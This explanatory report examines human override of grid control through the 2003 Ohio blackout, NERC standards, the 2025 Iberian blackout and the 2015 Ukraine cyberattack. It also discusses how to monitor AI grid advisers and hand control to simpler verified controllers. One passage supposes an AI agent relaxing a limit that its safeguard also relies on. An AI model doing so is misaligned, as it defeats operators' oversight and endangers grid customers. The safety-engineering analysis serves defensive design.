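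The trouble began on the grid of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator, MISO, monitored 37 grid areas and was supposed to warn their operators of danger. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, which had a different coordinator, PJM.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's model of the grid gives an unreliable result. While fixing it, an analyst turns off its automatic runs and forgets to turn them back on |
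| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit in northern Ohio trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarm software fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line touches a tree and trips for good |
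| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

The first three lines to fail, all major 345-kilovolt routes, tripped within 36 minutes while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. All three tripped because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them.

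Sammis-Star tripped for a different reason. Its protective relay divided voltage by current, and a low result normally means a short circuit. By then the voltage had fallen to 90.8% of normal and the current had risen to 120% of the line's rating. The result was about 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current (0.908 ÷ 1.2), low enough for the relay to disconnect the line even though it had no short circuit. After that, lines and power stations tripped too quickly for anyone to intervene.

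### How the alarms failed without an alarm

The alarm program got stuck while processing a single event, and new data piled up until its memory overflowed. FirstEnergy had a backup server in case the first one broke, but this did not protect it against a software fault. When the first server failed, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the stuck alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

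Most of the control system kept working. It collected valid measurements, could operate equipment, and sent accurate data to MISO and AEP. Operators who knew the alarms had stopped could have checked their displays line by line, though slowly. While both servers were down, a screen could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual 1 to 3. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last value received, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

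The failing servers automatically paged the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. If the IT staff had asked the control room whether alarms were arriving again, they would have discovered the problem 34 minutes earlier.

FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee with real-time operating experience told investigators that this failure didn't surprise him. The operators knew in general that the software could fail, but they still took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later. If he wrote it at the time, he seems to have told nobody.

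### The telephone warnings

AEP called at 14:32 to ask about the Star-South Canton line, which had briefly tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no sign of this. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP's staff then began to wonder whether their reading, which was correct, was a "fluke".

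More warnings came from 15:35 onward. The Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. MISO called about what would happen if the Hanna-Juniper line tripped, although it had already tripped four minutes earlier. A tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, which FirstEnergy's screens correctly showed as still carrying power. At 15:56 PJM warned that Sammis-Star was overloaded. FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this and concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

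The two sides also used different limits for that line. FirstEnergy's emergency rating was 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit of power flow), while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have been 112% of PJM's limit but 92% of FirstEnergy's. The Task Force doesn't link this difference to the failed warning, but the difference shows how operators in two control rooms can read the same correct measurement and disagree about whether there is an emergency.

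The callers were independent sources of information, like the separate sensor in the earlier example, so the operators should have used the calls to check the alarm system. Instead, they relied on the faulty alarm system to check the calls. They also rarely shared what they heard, and any single call could have been about a problem on someone else's system. They worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs, and had no wall map showing the whole grid.

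### One model that failed visibly and one that didn't

MISO should have been able to see what FirstEnergy missed. Its state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate power flows, failed at 12:15 because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this by about 13:00 but went to lunch without restoring the automatic runs. By the time colleagues noticed at about 14:40, another line had tripped and the model was wrong again. An operator mistakenly insisted that this line was in service, which delayed the repair further. The program was back in full automatic operation by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

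MISO also used a simpler tool to monitor selected groups of lines. After 15:05 this tool still counted Harding-Chamberlin as in service, so it predicted no overload if Hanna-Juniper was lost. The state estimator's fault was detectable because its calculated flows didn't match the measured ones, but the simpler tool's output looked normal even though it relied on outdated information about the grid. Of the software failures that day, this one most resembles an AI adviser that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

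### Which condition for override failed first

Noticing the fault was the first of the six override conditions to fail. The operators had the authority to cut off customers to protect the grid, and the policies of NERC, the organisation that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, also gave them the responsibility to do so. Their connection to the equipment mostly worked.

By the time the operators discovered the software failure, most of their time to act had passed. FirstEnergy's grid stopped meeting the N-1 rule at 15:05, an hour before Sammis-Star tripped. If the operators could have shed enough load within 10 minutes of deciding to, they would have had about 50 minutes to decide had they understood the danger at once. At 15:42, when one of them first reported the software problem, they had about 14 minutes left to decide. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports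 that more than 90 minutes passed between the last alarm and the first suspicion that the alarm software had failed.

Cutting off some customers would probably have saved the rest. The Task Force modelled two moments:

- Before 15:41, shedding 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of normal. Another 500 would have raised it to 96.6%. Star-South Canton might have hit the tree anyway, but the modelling indicates that Sammis-Star would have stayed in service.
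- Just before 16:05:57, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts to raise the voltage from 90.8% to 95.9% and bring the load on Sammis-Star down from 120% to 101% of its rating.

The larger figure is about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon and 2.4% of what the blackout eventually cut off. One investigator, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, said the outage would have remained "a local Ohio problem".

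It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have done this in time. It could disconnect only a few customers remotely and had to send staff to disconnect the others. NERC later ordered it to develop the ability to shed 1,500 megawatts within 10 minutes, which suggests that it lacked this ability in 2003. Its operators also had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance. With working alarms, they would have learned that a line had tripped, but FirstEnergy didn't routinely simulate the effects of a further loss, so they might still have missed that the grid could no longer survive one.

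AEP had better information but also chose a remedy that wouldn't have worked. At 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Such cuts take 30 to 60 minutes, and this one would have had little effect because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

After 15:42, the IT staff and operators discussed restarting the entire control system, a step that fixed the alarms early the next morning. They decided against it that afternoon because they would have had even less information during the restart, when the grid was most fragile. A fallback for a monitoring tool therefore has to be running before anyone needs to switch the tool off.

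### The rules that followed

NERC found seven violations of its standards by FirstEnergy and the two coordinators, but it had no power to enforce those standards. The Task Force's main recommendation was to create mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress did this in section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which FERC, the US federal energy regulator, implemented with an order in February 2006. NERC's standards now become mandatory and enforceable once FERC approves them.

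The main standard for operators is NERC's TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*. *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026*, from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, gives 1 April 2024 as the date TOP-001-6 became enforceable in the province. NERC's TOP-010-1(i), *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, covers the tools operators use. The table compares the requirements of both standards with what went wrong in 2003.

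| Failure in 2003 | Requirement |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy took no emergency action | The company "shall act to maintain the reliability of its Transmission Operator Area" (TOP-001-6, R1) |
| FirstEnergy didn't simulate the next loss | A real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes (TOP-001-6, R13) |
| Neighbours didn't know that FirstEnergy had lost its alarms | Notice to the coordinator and affected neighbours of unplanned monitoring outages of 30 minutes or more (TOP-001-6, R9) |
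| IT staff worked on the servers without telling the operators | Operators have authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring tools (TOP-001-6, R16) |
| Companies used different limits for one line | Where limits differ, the strictest applies (TOP-001-6, R18) |
| The alarm software failed silently | "an alarm process monitor that provides notification(s) to its System Operators" when the alarm processor fails (TOP-010-1(i), R4) |

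NERC imposes the same alarm-monitor requirement on reliability coordinators in IRO-018-1(i). In 2003, MISO was also hindered by the lack of a signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy. IRO-001-4, in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions*, addresses this by making coordinators responsible for acting or directing others to act.

The alarm monitor took many years to become a requirement. FERC issued its order on the two standards on 22 September 2016, 13 years after the blackout, according to a NERC filing of November 2016. The other requirements depend on the monitor more than the table suggests, because a company can't report an outage it hasn't noticed. The 30-minute threshold for reporting is also long, given that in 2003 the second line tripped 26 minutes after the first.

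In February 2004, NERC ordered that operators receive at least five days a year of emergency drills with realistic simulations. The Task Force wanted IT staff trained too, with both groups practising how to recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems. It also recommended protection from lawsuits and retaliation for operators who shed load under approved guidelines. The requirements in TOP-001-6 include the duty to act but not this protection. An operator who cuts off half a million people to prevent a blackout can't easily prove afterwards that the blackout would have happened, so without protection, waiting may be the safest choice for the operator.

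### What a monitor for an AI adviser would have to detect

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples of what the alarm rule requires. The simplest of these raise an alert when a program stops sending a regular signal. Such a monitor would detect that an AI adviser had crashed, but it might have missed FirstEnergy's fault, because after the restart at 15:08 the alarm program was running and producing nothing. A stronger test would simulate an event, such as a line trip, and check that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. The equivalent for an AI adviser is a test case with a known answer, run every few minutes alongside the real cases.

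The monitor would also have to detect old data. An adviser whose inputs froze at 14:54 could keep recommending sensible actions for the grid as it was then, like the pens that kept drawing a flat line. Checking the time stamp on every input is easy and would catch this.

The adviser may also have a wrong picture of the grid. Suppose its model has a line in service and carrying 500 megawatts, while the meter at the neighbour's end reads zero. The mismatch shows that something is wrong before anyone knows what. A check of this kind exposed the fault in MISO's state estimator. NERC lists mismatches with real-time data among the criteria for judging the quality of an analysis, and requires companies to describe how they will show that quality to operators. An AI that goes straight from measurements to a recommendation may never calculate a flow to compare with a meter, so its designers would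 have to make it output one.

A bad recommendation based on good data is the hardest to detect, because no meter measures what the best action would have been. A monitor can simulate the recommended action with conventional software and raise an alert if it would leave the grid outside its limits. It should also run a simulation when the AI recommends nothing. At 15:10 on 14 August, an AI that failed to recommend a necessary action would have produced the same output as one monitoring a healthy grid, but a conventional N-1 simulation with the correct line status would have shown that action was needed. The simulation has to get that status from a different source from the AI's, or the same wrong data will cause the same mistake in both programs. Even then, it can show only that an action is unsafe, not that a safe action was a poor choice, for example because it cut off more customers than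 necessary.

Finally, the alert has to reach the system operators. In 2003, FirstEnergy's servers sent warnings to IT staff, who didn't pass them on. For this reason, the requirement in TOP-010-1(i) specifies system operators as the recipients. A utility that buys its AI from a supplier could repeat the problem if alerts go to the supplier's engineers, who may see that the model's accuracy has degraded and open a repair ticket while the control room continues to follow its advice.

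## Automatic protection faster than people, and the Iberian blackout

In Ohio in 2003, an hour passed between the first line failure near Cleveland and the start of the cascade. On 28 April 2025, the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the first large loss of generation, which is too fast for any override procedure. The Last Time To Decide is the deadline minus the lead time. If equipment will fail in 10 seconds and the remedy takes 30, that time has already passed when the problem appears.

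People can still control such decisions by making them in advance. Engineers choose what the equipment will do, a reviewer approves it, and operators decide when to arm it. Accountability then falls mainly on the people who designed, approved and set the equipment, because the operator on duty cannot intervene in time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept AI without a person in the loop where humans are "physically too slow to act", provided the design and its safeguards assure safety. North American grid companies already have rules for that kind of assurance, but the rules were written for equipment with fixed logic.

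### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme detects a condition that engineers specified beforehand and responds automatically, for example by tripping generators, cutting off load or reconfiguring the network. It disconnects healthy equipment to protect the rest of the grid, whereas an ordinary protective relay disconnects a faulty line to protect the line itself.

The city in the earlier example consumes 1,400 megawatts through two lines, each able to carry 1,000. A scheme for it could work as follows.

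1. The scheme arms itself, or an operator arms it, whenever the city draws more than 1,000 megawatts.

2. Relays detect that one of the lines has opened.

3. A signal goes to substations in the city.

4. Breakers there cut off 400 megawatts of load, and the remaining line carries 1,000.

The whole sequence can take a fraction of a second. If the two lines carry power out of a region with many power stations, the scheme would trip generators instead.

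Such a scheme lets the operator carry more power on the existing lines while still satisfying the N-1 rule, which is cheaper than building a third line. But the grid then depends on the scheme. If it fails to act, the remaining line carries 140% of its limit. If it acts by mistake, 400 megawatts of customers lose power while both lines are working.

### Who answers for a scheme under PRC-012

NERC's standard for these schemes is PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC approved it in 2017, and it took effect in the United States on 1 January 2021. It divides the work among several organisations.

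| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design for review | The owner: a transmission owner, generator owner or distribution provider that owns all or part of the scheme | Before the scheme enters service, changes its function or retires |
| Review the design | The reliability coordinator | Within four months, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Resolve any reliability problems and obtain approval | The owner | Before the scheme enters service |
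| Evaluate whether the scheme still works for the current grid | The planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Test the scheme | The owner | At least every six years, or twelve for a scheme with limited impact |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | The owner | Within 120 days, unless both sides agree otherwise |

The evaluation covers two kinds of failure. If one component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements the scheme was meant to secure. If one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and keep equipment and voltages within their limits. Schemes with limited impact are exempt from both tests, but only if neither their failure nor their mistaken operation could contribute to a cascade or instability.

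In the city, the owner could meet the first requirement by installing two sets of relays and two communication channels. It could also arm five blocks of 100 megawatts when four would be enough, so that the scheme still works if one breaker sticks. But a mistaken operation might then cut off 500 megawatts instead of 400, and the grid has to withstand that too. NERC's guidance also allows manual action as a backup, if operators can complete it within the time the overloaded equipment's rating allows.

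### If a learned model ran the scheme

A learned model is attractive because it could tailor the response. A fixed rule for the city has to be set for a bad case, so it always cuts 400 megawatts, while a model that accounted for temperature and wind on the remaining line might calculate that 250 was enough.

A second copy of the model, like FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003, helps if a computer breaks but not if the software is wrong. Suppose each computer is out of service 1% of the time, and the model misjudges 0.5% of the events that call for action. One computer would miss about 1.5% of those events. Two computers, either of which can trip the breakers, would miss about 0.51%, and ten would still miss 0.5%.

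A second channel of a different design does better even if it is less accurate. If the second computer uses a fixed rule that misjudges 2% of events, and its errors are independent of the model's, the scheme misses less than 0.05% of them. But either channel can now cause a mistaken trip. Requiring both to agree would reduce mistaken trips but increase missed ones, so the owner must decide which error the grid can better withstand.

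PRC-012 requires the grid to survive the failure of one component, but it doesn't specify whether two copies of one model count as one component or two. A careful reviewer would count them as one. The grid would then have to survive whether the model trips nothing or trips everything it can reach. Checking this is easier than checking the model's reasoning. If the grid has 1,000 megawatts of reserve and the model can trip 2,000 megawatts of generation, the design fails. If the owner connects the model to only 900 megawatts, the reserve covers its worst mistaken trip, although the reviewer must still check line flows and voltages.

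Another difficulty is that retraining a model would seem to require a new review, which can take four months. PRC-012 treats a change to a scheme's logic as a functional modification unless it only corrects an existing error, and a retrained model may respond differently to thousands of situations. A supplier that updates its models every week would find this unworkable, but without a new review, the coordinator would have approved only a model that is no longer in use.

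The duty to analyse each operation would suit a learned model well if the records exist. Zhang and colleagues propose logging an AI agent's inputs, model version and random seed so that engineers can reconstruct its decisions. PRC-012 places the duty to analyse operations on the scheme's owner, not the model's supplier. The owner would need a contract that guarantees access to all three, or it would have to answer for a decision it can't reproduce.

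### A simple controller that takes over

Another design lets the learned model run the equipment in normal conditions but lets a simpler controller override it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that transfers control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover. Google's on-site check of its AI's cooling settings applied part of this principle.

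The switch has to act before the system reaches its limit, because the simple controller also needs time. For a voltage that must stay below a limit, the handover level is

limit − (fastest expected rise × reaction time) − measurement error.

Suppose the limit is 435 kilovolts, the voltage can rise by 0.5 kilovolts a second, the simple controller needs 6 seconds to take effect, and the meter may be wrong by 1 kilovolt. The switch must then hand over at 431 kilovolts. If the voltage rises twice as fast as assumed, it gains 6 kilovolts in those 6 seconds and reaches 437, even with an accurate meter. The voltage exceeds the limit even though the proof is valid, because the proof relied on a wrong assumption about the grid.

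The simple controller also needs its own measurements and its own copy of the limits. Otherwise, an AI agent that relaxes a limit to make a problem solvable could also relax it for the safeguard. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues want an external veto over the problem an agent sets itself, not over the action it then chooses.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the easiest to justify on a grid, because engineers need to prove only the simple, non-AI part. As a technical report, the document offers guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a companion document that Sharma and Pursiainen discuss, concentrates on whether people can observe an AI system, transfer control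 away from it and verify that the transfer works.

Even a safety function without AI can protect only against dangers that somebody specified. Spain's automatic defences worked as designed, but their design did not cover the events of the 2025 blackout.

### How Spain controlled voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off power to about 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a Cambridge working paper for non-technical readers. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports lost loads of 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel that carried out the official investigation. The panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

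Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment and does no useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current and produces it when it carries a light one, so voltages tend to rise when flows fall. Reactive power can't travel far without large differences in voltage, so each region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

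Spain had three main ones, each with a weakness.

Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously. Bialek counts only ten that were providing voltage support that day, few of them in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. The operator had instructed another to connect, but it wasn't ready in time.

Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power when connected. Spanish operators switched them by hand.

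Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, but the rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 10 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts it generates would absorb 30 units at 300 megawatts, 10 units at 100 megawatts, and none if it tripped, even if the voltage was already too high.

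The safety margin was also small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Generators in Spain had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report. The grid could therefore legally reach the voltage above which some generators were free to disconnect.

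### What the operators did beforehand

Two episodes of oscillation, in which power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth, disturbed the grid in the half hour before the blackout. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, took several steps to counter the oscillations.

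| Action | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnected 10 transmission lines | A stronger network | Less current on each line, so higher voltage |
| Reduced exports to France | Smaller flows across Spain | Lighter lines, so higher voltage |
| Disconnected some shunt reactors | Raise the voltage during the swings | Less equipment absorbing reactive power |
| Set the direct-current link to France to constant power | Damp the oscillations | The link kept exporting after Spain began to lose generation |

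These steps followed a protocol that the French and Spanish operators had agreed on. According to ENTSO-E, the steps damped the oscillations, and voltages rose but stayed within the permitted range. The operators had authority, working equipment, a procedure and time to use it. However, damping the oscillations also moved the grid closer to a problem that the procedure did not address.

*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, is more critical. It estimates that the damping of the oscillations was close to zero in the periods it examined, and concludes that the operators treated symptoms rather than the cause. It also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The software operators use to assess grid security typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, so they can take several actions before it shows the effect of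 the first. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review, and Iberdrola supplied much of the data, but the point about timing applies to any control room.

An AI assistant that recommended the same steps would have appeared to work well, because each step followed the procedure and the oscillations subsided. To catch the problem, someone would have had to check how each action affected the voltage as well as the oscillations.

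### From rising voltage to blackout

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kilovolts. The table combines the times in ENTSO-E's slides with Power Magazine's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
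| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar trips in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Small generators worsened the problem in the first minute. About 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected, for reasons the panel couldn't establish. Net demand on local networks rose by about another 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off automatically when the voltage got too high.

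Each plant that tripped made another trip more likely. It stopped absorbing reactive power and stopped sending current through the lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power too. Voltage rose again and reached the trip setting of another plant.

At 12:32, about 58% of the reactive capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. Connecting the rest might have helped, but operators would have had to recognise the danger, choose the reactors and switch them by hand within 57 seconds, before the Granada transformer tripped. The next large trip came 19 seconds later. Of the six conditions for an override, enough time was the only one that nobody could have met at that point.

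### Why the automatic defences didn't stop it

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which protects a grid with too little generation by cutting off customers in stages as frequency falls. Power Magazine reports that it operated as designed on 28 April and that the panel found its performance consistent with the rules.

However, frequency was the wrong signal for this cascade, which began with high voltage. Frequency fell only after several power stations had gone offline. EPRI notes that disconnecting load at that stage can make high voltage worse, because the lines then carry less power. Some of the local circuits that such schemes disconnect also contain solar panels, so the grid loses generation along with demand. The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised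 with the rest of the European grid either.

Other automatic devices drove the collapse. Each power station has relays that disconnect it when the voltage threatens its equipment. The panel found that many relay settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, and some disconnected instantly, without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A relay set this way protects its own plant but raises the voltage for every other plant. Fast automatic protection can therefore lead to common-cause failure when hundreds of devices respond to the same condition in the same way.

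The European scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, which was too slow for the Iberian blackout. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the final report stating that voltage in Spain was above 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds. By the scale's definition, there was no voltage violation in Spain, even though this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

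A remedial action scheme would have helped only if engineers had foreseen this cascade and given the scheme a trigger for it. A learned model would have had the same limitation. No cascade of this kind had happened in continental Europe before, so developers would have had to simulate one for the training data, and anyone who thought to do that could also have written a fixed rule.

The panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors, which is much simpler than AI. A controller that measures the voltage at its own substation and connects a reactor when that voltage gets too high is close to the verified backup described above. It would need a delay to avoid reacting to every swing of an oscillation. The second oscillation that day took about 5 seconds per cycle, so the controller might average the voltage over 5 seconds before acting. It would then have to act at the start of a voltage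 rise, because a 5-second delay would have been short enough in the minute after 12:32:00 but too long after 12:33:16, when the next trips came within a second or two.

In North America, a reactor controller that measures and switches at a single station falls outside NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme, so PRC-012 would not require a review of it. That is reasonable for one device, but if a company installed fifty with the same settings, somebody should check how they behave together.

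The panel also wants generators to respond to voltage itself, Spain to adopt the 420-kilovolt limit, grid operators to verify protection settings, and defence plans to cover fast changes in voltage. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

People became useful again after the grid had collapsed, when there was time to make decisions. Portugal took up to 12 hours to recover and parts of Spain up to 16. Several attempts to restart areas from their own power stations failed, and crews had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Voice communications also broke down at some local network companies and generators. The panel calls for realistic restart tests every three years, because operators almost never have to use their restart plans for real.

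### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed power stations that had a duty to regulate voltage but, it said, did not absorb reactive power as required. It added that its own reactors and capacitors had worked correctly and were not suited to replacing the continuous voltage control those stations had to provide.

The Spanish government's report, as quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, supports part of this. The operator told the government that practically all the generators had absorbed too little reactive power at some point that morning. Information from the generators confirmed this for "several" thermal units, some of which had produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

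EPRI's review reports that the number of large conventional generators online with voltage control was the lowest in recent years. A unit scheduled for the day had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI says it is unclear whether the grid operator met its own published minimum. Bialek says the underlying cause was that Spain concentrated on adding renewable generation and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid.

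The two sides also assess the link to France differently. In a press note on its report, Red Eléctrica says that setting the link to constant power did not deprive Spain of any European support. Bialek points out that the setting kept power flowing out while Spain was short of it. Both can be right, since the alternating-current lines kept bringing in support until they tripped.

ENTSO-E's panel refused to decide who was liable and left that to the national authorities, but its technical findings show why the dispute is hard to resolve. Conventional generators had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. The requirement set no response time, and a generator that missed it faced no economic consequence. A plant could therefore miss the reference value for a quarter of the time, including the minutes when the voltage was dangerous, and still comply. Wind and solar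 plants could follow the rules exactly and still make the voltage worse.

This accountability rule specified who had to act but not what action the grid needed. A utility could make the same mistake by requiring an AI controller's forecasts or settings to be accurate 99% of the time. That requirement would not cover the other 1%, where the failures that matter are likely to be.

According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the investigating panel got timely data from Portugal and France but had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies. The panel's final recommendations include a permanent framework for sharing data, so that future investigators won't have to negotiate for it.

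### Did AI systems fail to give warning?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, use the blackout as an example of AI failure. They write that the grid had "extensive AI integration" and that AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive".

The published evidence doesn't support this. Xiao and colleagues don't name any AI system, its owner or its task, and they cite no source for their sentence saying the systems failed. When they mention the blackout in their introduction, they cite an article from 2022, three years before it happened. AI doesn't appear in the official panel's slides, which include the full list of root causes in simplified form, or in the summary on the investigation's web page, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Power Magazine's long account of the final report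 doesn't mention it either.

Their description of the trigger is also out of date. They attribute the blackout to the loss of about 15 gigawatts within five seconds, a figure that circulated in the first days and appears in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025), published on 30 April. The panel's sequence of events begins with a rise in voltage and three groups of trips totalling 2.01 gigawatts over 21 seconds.

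None of this rules out the use of AI, and forecasting software in Spain may well have included machine learning. EPRI, which worked from the panel's earlier factual report and the two Spanish reports, notes that they contain no information on which decision-support tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how those tools performed. The claim is therefore unsupported but not disproved, and the blackout shouldn't count as a documented failure of AI.

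Xiao and colleagues' claim that the grid's measurements were incomplete is better supported. Network operators could not observe most solar installations below 1 megawatt. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) argues that they also could not observe sustained overvoltage at collector substations, which gather the output of several renewable plants. An AI that used the same measurements would have lacked the same information.

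A warning would also have needed to come early. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. With an alert at that time, operators could have brought more conventional plants online, kept more reactors connected or chosen different measures against the oscillations. An alert at 12:32:00, however accurate, would have given them less than a minute, and only equipment already set to act could have responded in time.

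## Cyberattacks on Ukraine and Poland, and control without the control system

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. In December 2025, coordinated attacks in Poland disabled remote control at about 30 wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heat plant. The attacks in both countries targeted ordinary control systems rather than AI, but they took away the normal means of running the equipment, as a failed or hijacked AI controller might. They therefore show whether operators have another way to control the equipment and a fallback that works. Operators in Ukraine had time to act but no working path to the equipment, whereas those in the last minute before the Iberian blackout had a path but no time to use it.

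### Operators who could only watch

*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, a conference paper by engineers at a maker of grid equipment (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), puts the first attack at 15:30 on 23 December. The second company lost control a minute later and the third at about 16:00. According to a US government alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the staff's keyboards and mice stopped responding, and they watched on their screens as somebody else opened the breakers. The alert relies on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations because the investigators couldn't examine the technical evidence themselves. Its public version, updated in 2021, attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

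The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations, and the companies lost over 130 megawatts of load. At 16:10, operators at one company disabled an account the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to another. The operators later shut down the whole control system. Another attempt to cut off remote access came in time to save only one substation.

Unlike FirstEnergy's staff in 2003, the Ukrainian operators knew at once that something was wrong, but they then lost other ways to find out how bad it was. A flood of automated calls blocked customers from reporting outages. Kyivoblenergo, the company serving the Kyiv region, said the calls slowed its response because its screens were also down. At one company, the attackers disabled the internal telephone system that linked head office with regional offices and substations. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian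 hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that one control centre also lost its backup power at 18:00.

### Restoring supply by hand

The companies sent technicians to the substations to operate the breakers on site. Power was back within about six hours. Thirty Kyivoblenergo substations were disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

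None of the companies had a plan for attackers using their control systems against them. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the companies' experience of running the network manually. It warns that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation, so fewer staff there may have kept that skill.

Manual operation lasted far longer than the blackout, so a fallback designed to last one evening would have been inadequate. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the substation breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The attackers had ruined devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, and neither field crews nor the manufacturer could repair them. The companies also couldn't trust their networks enough to return to normal operation.

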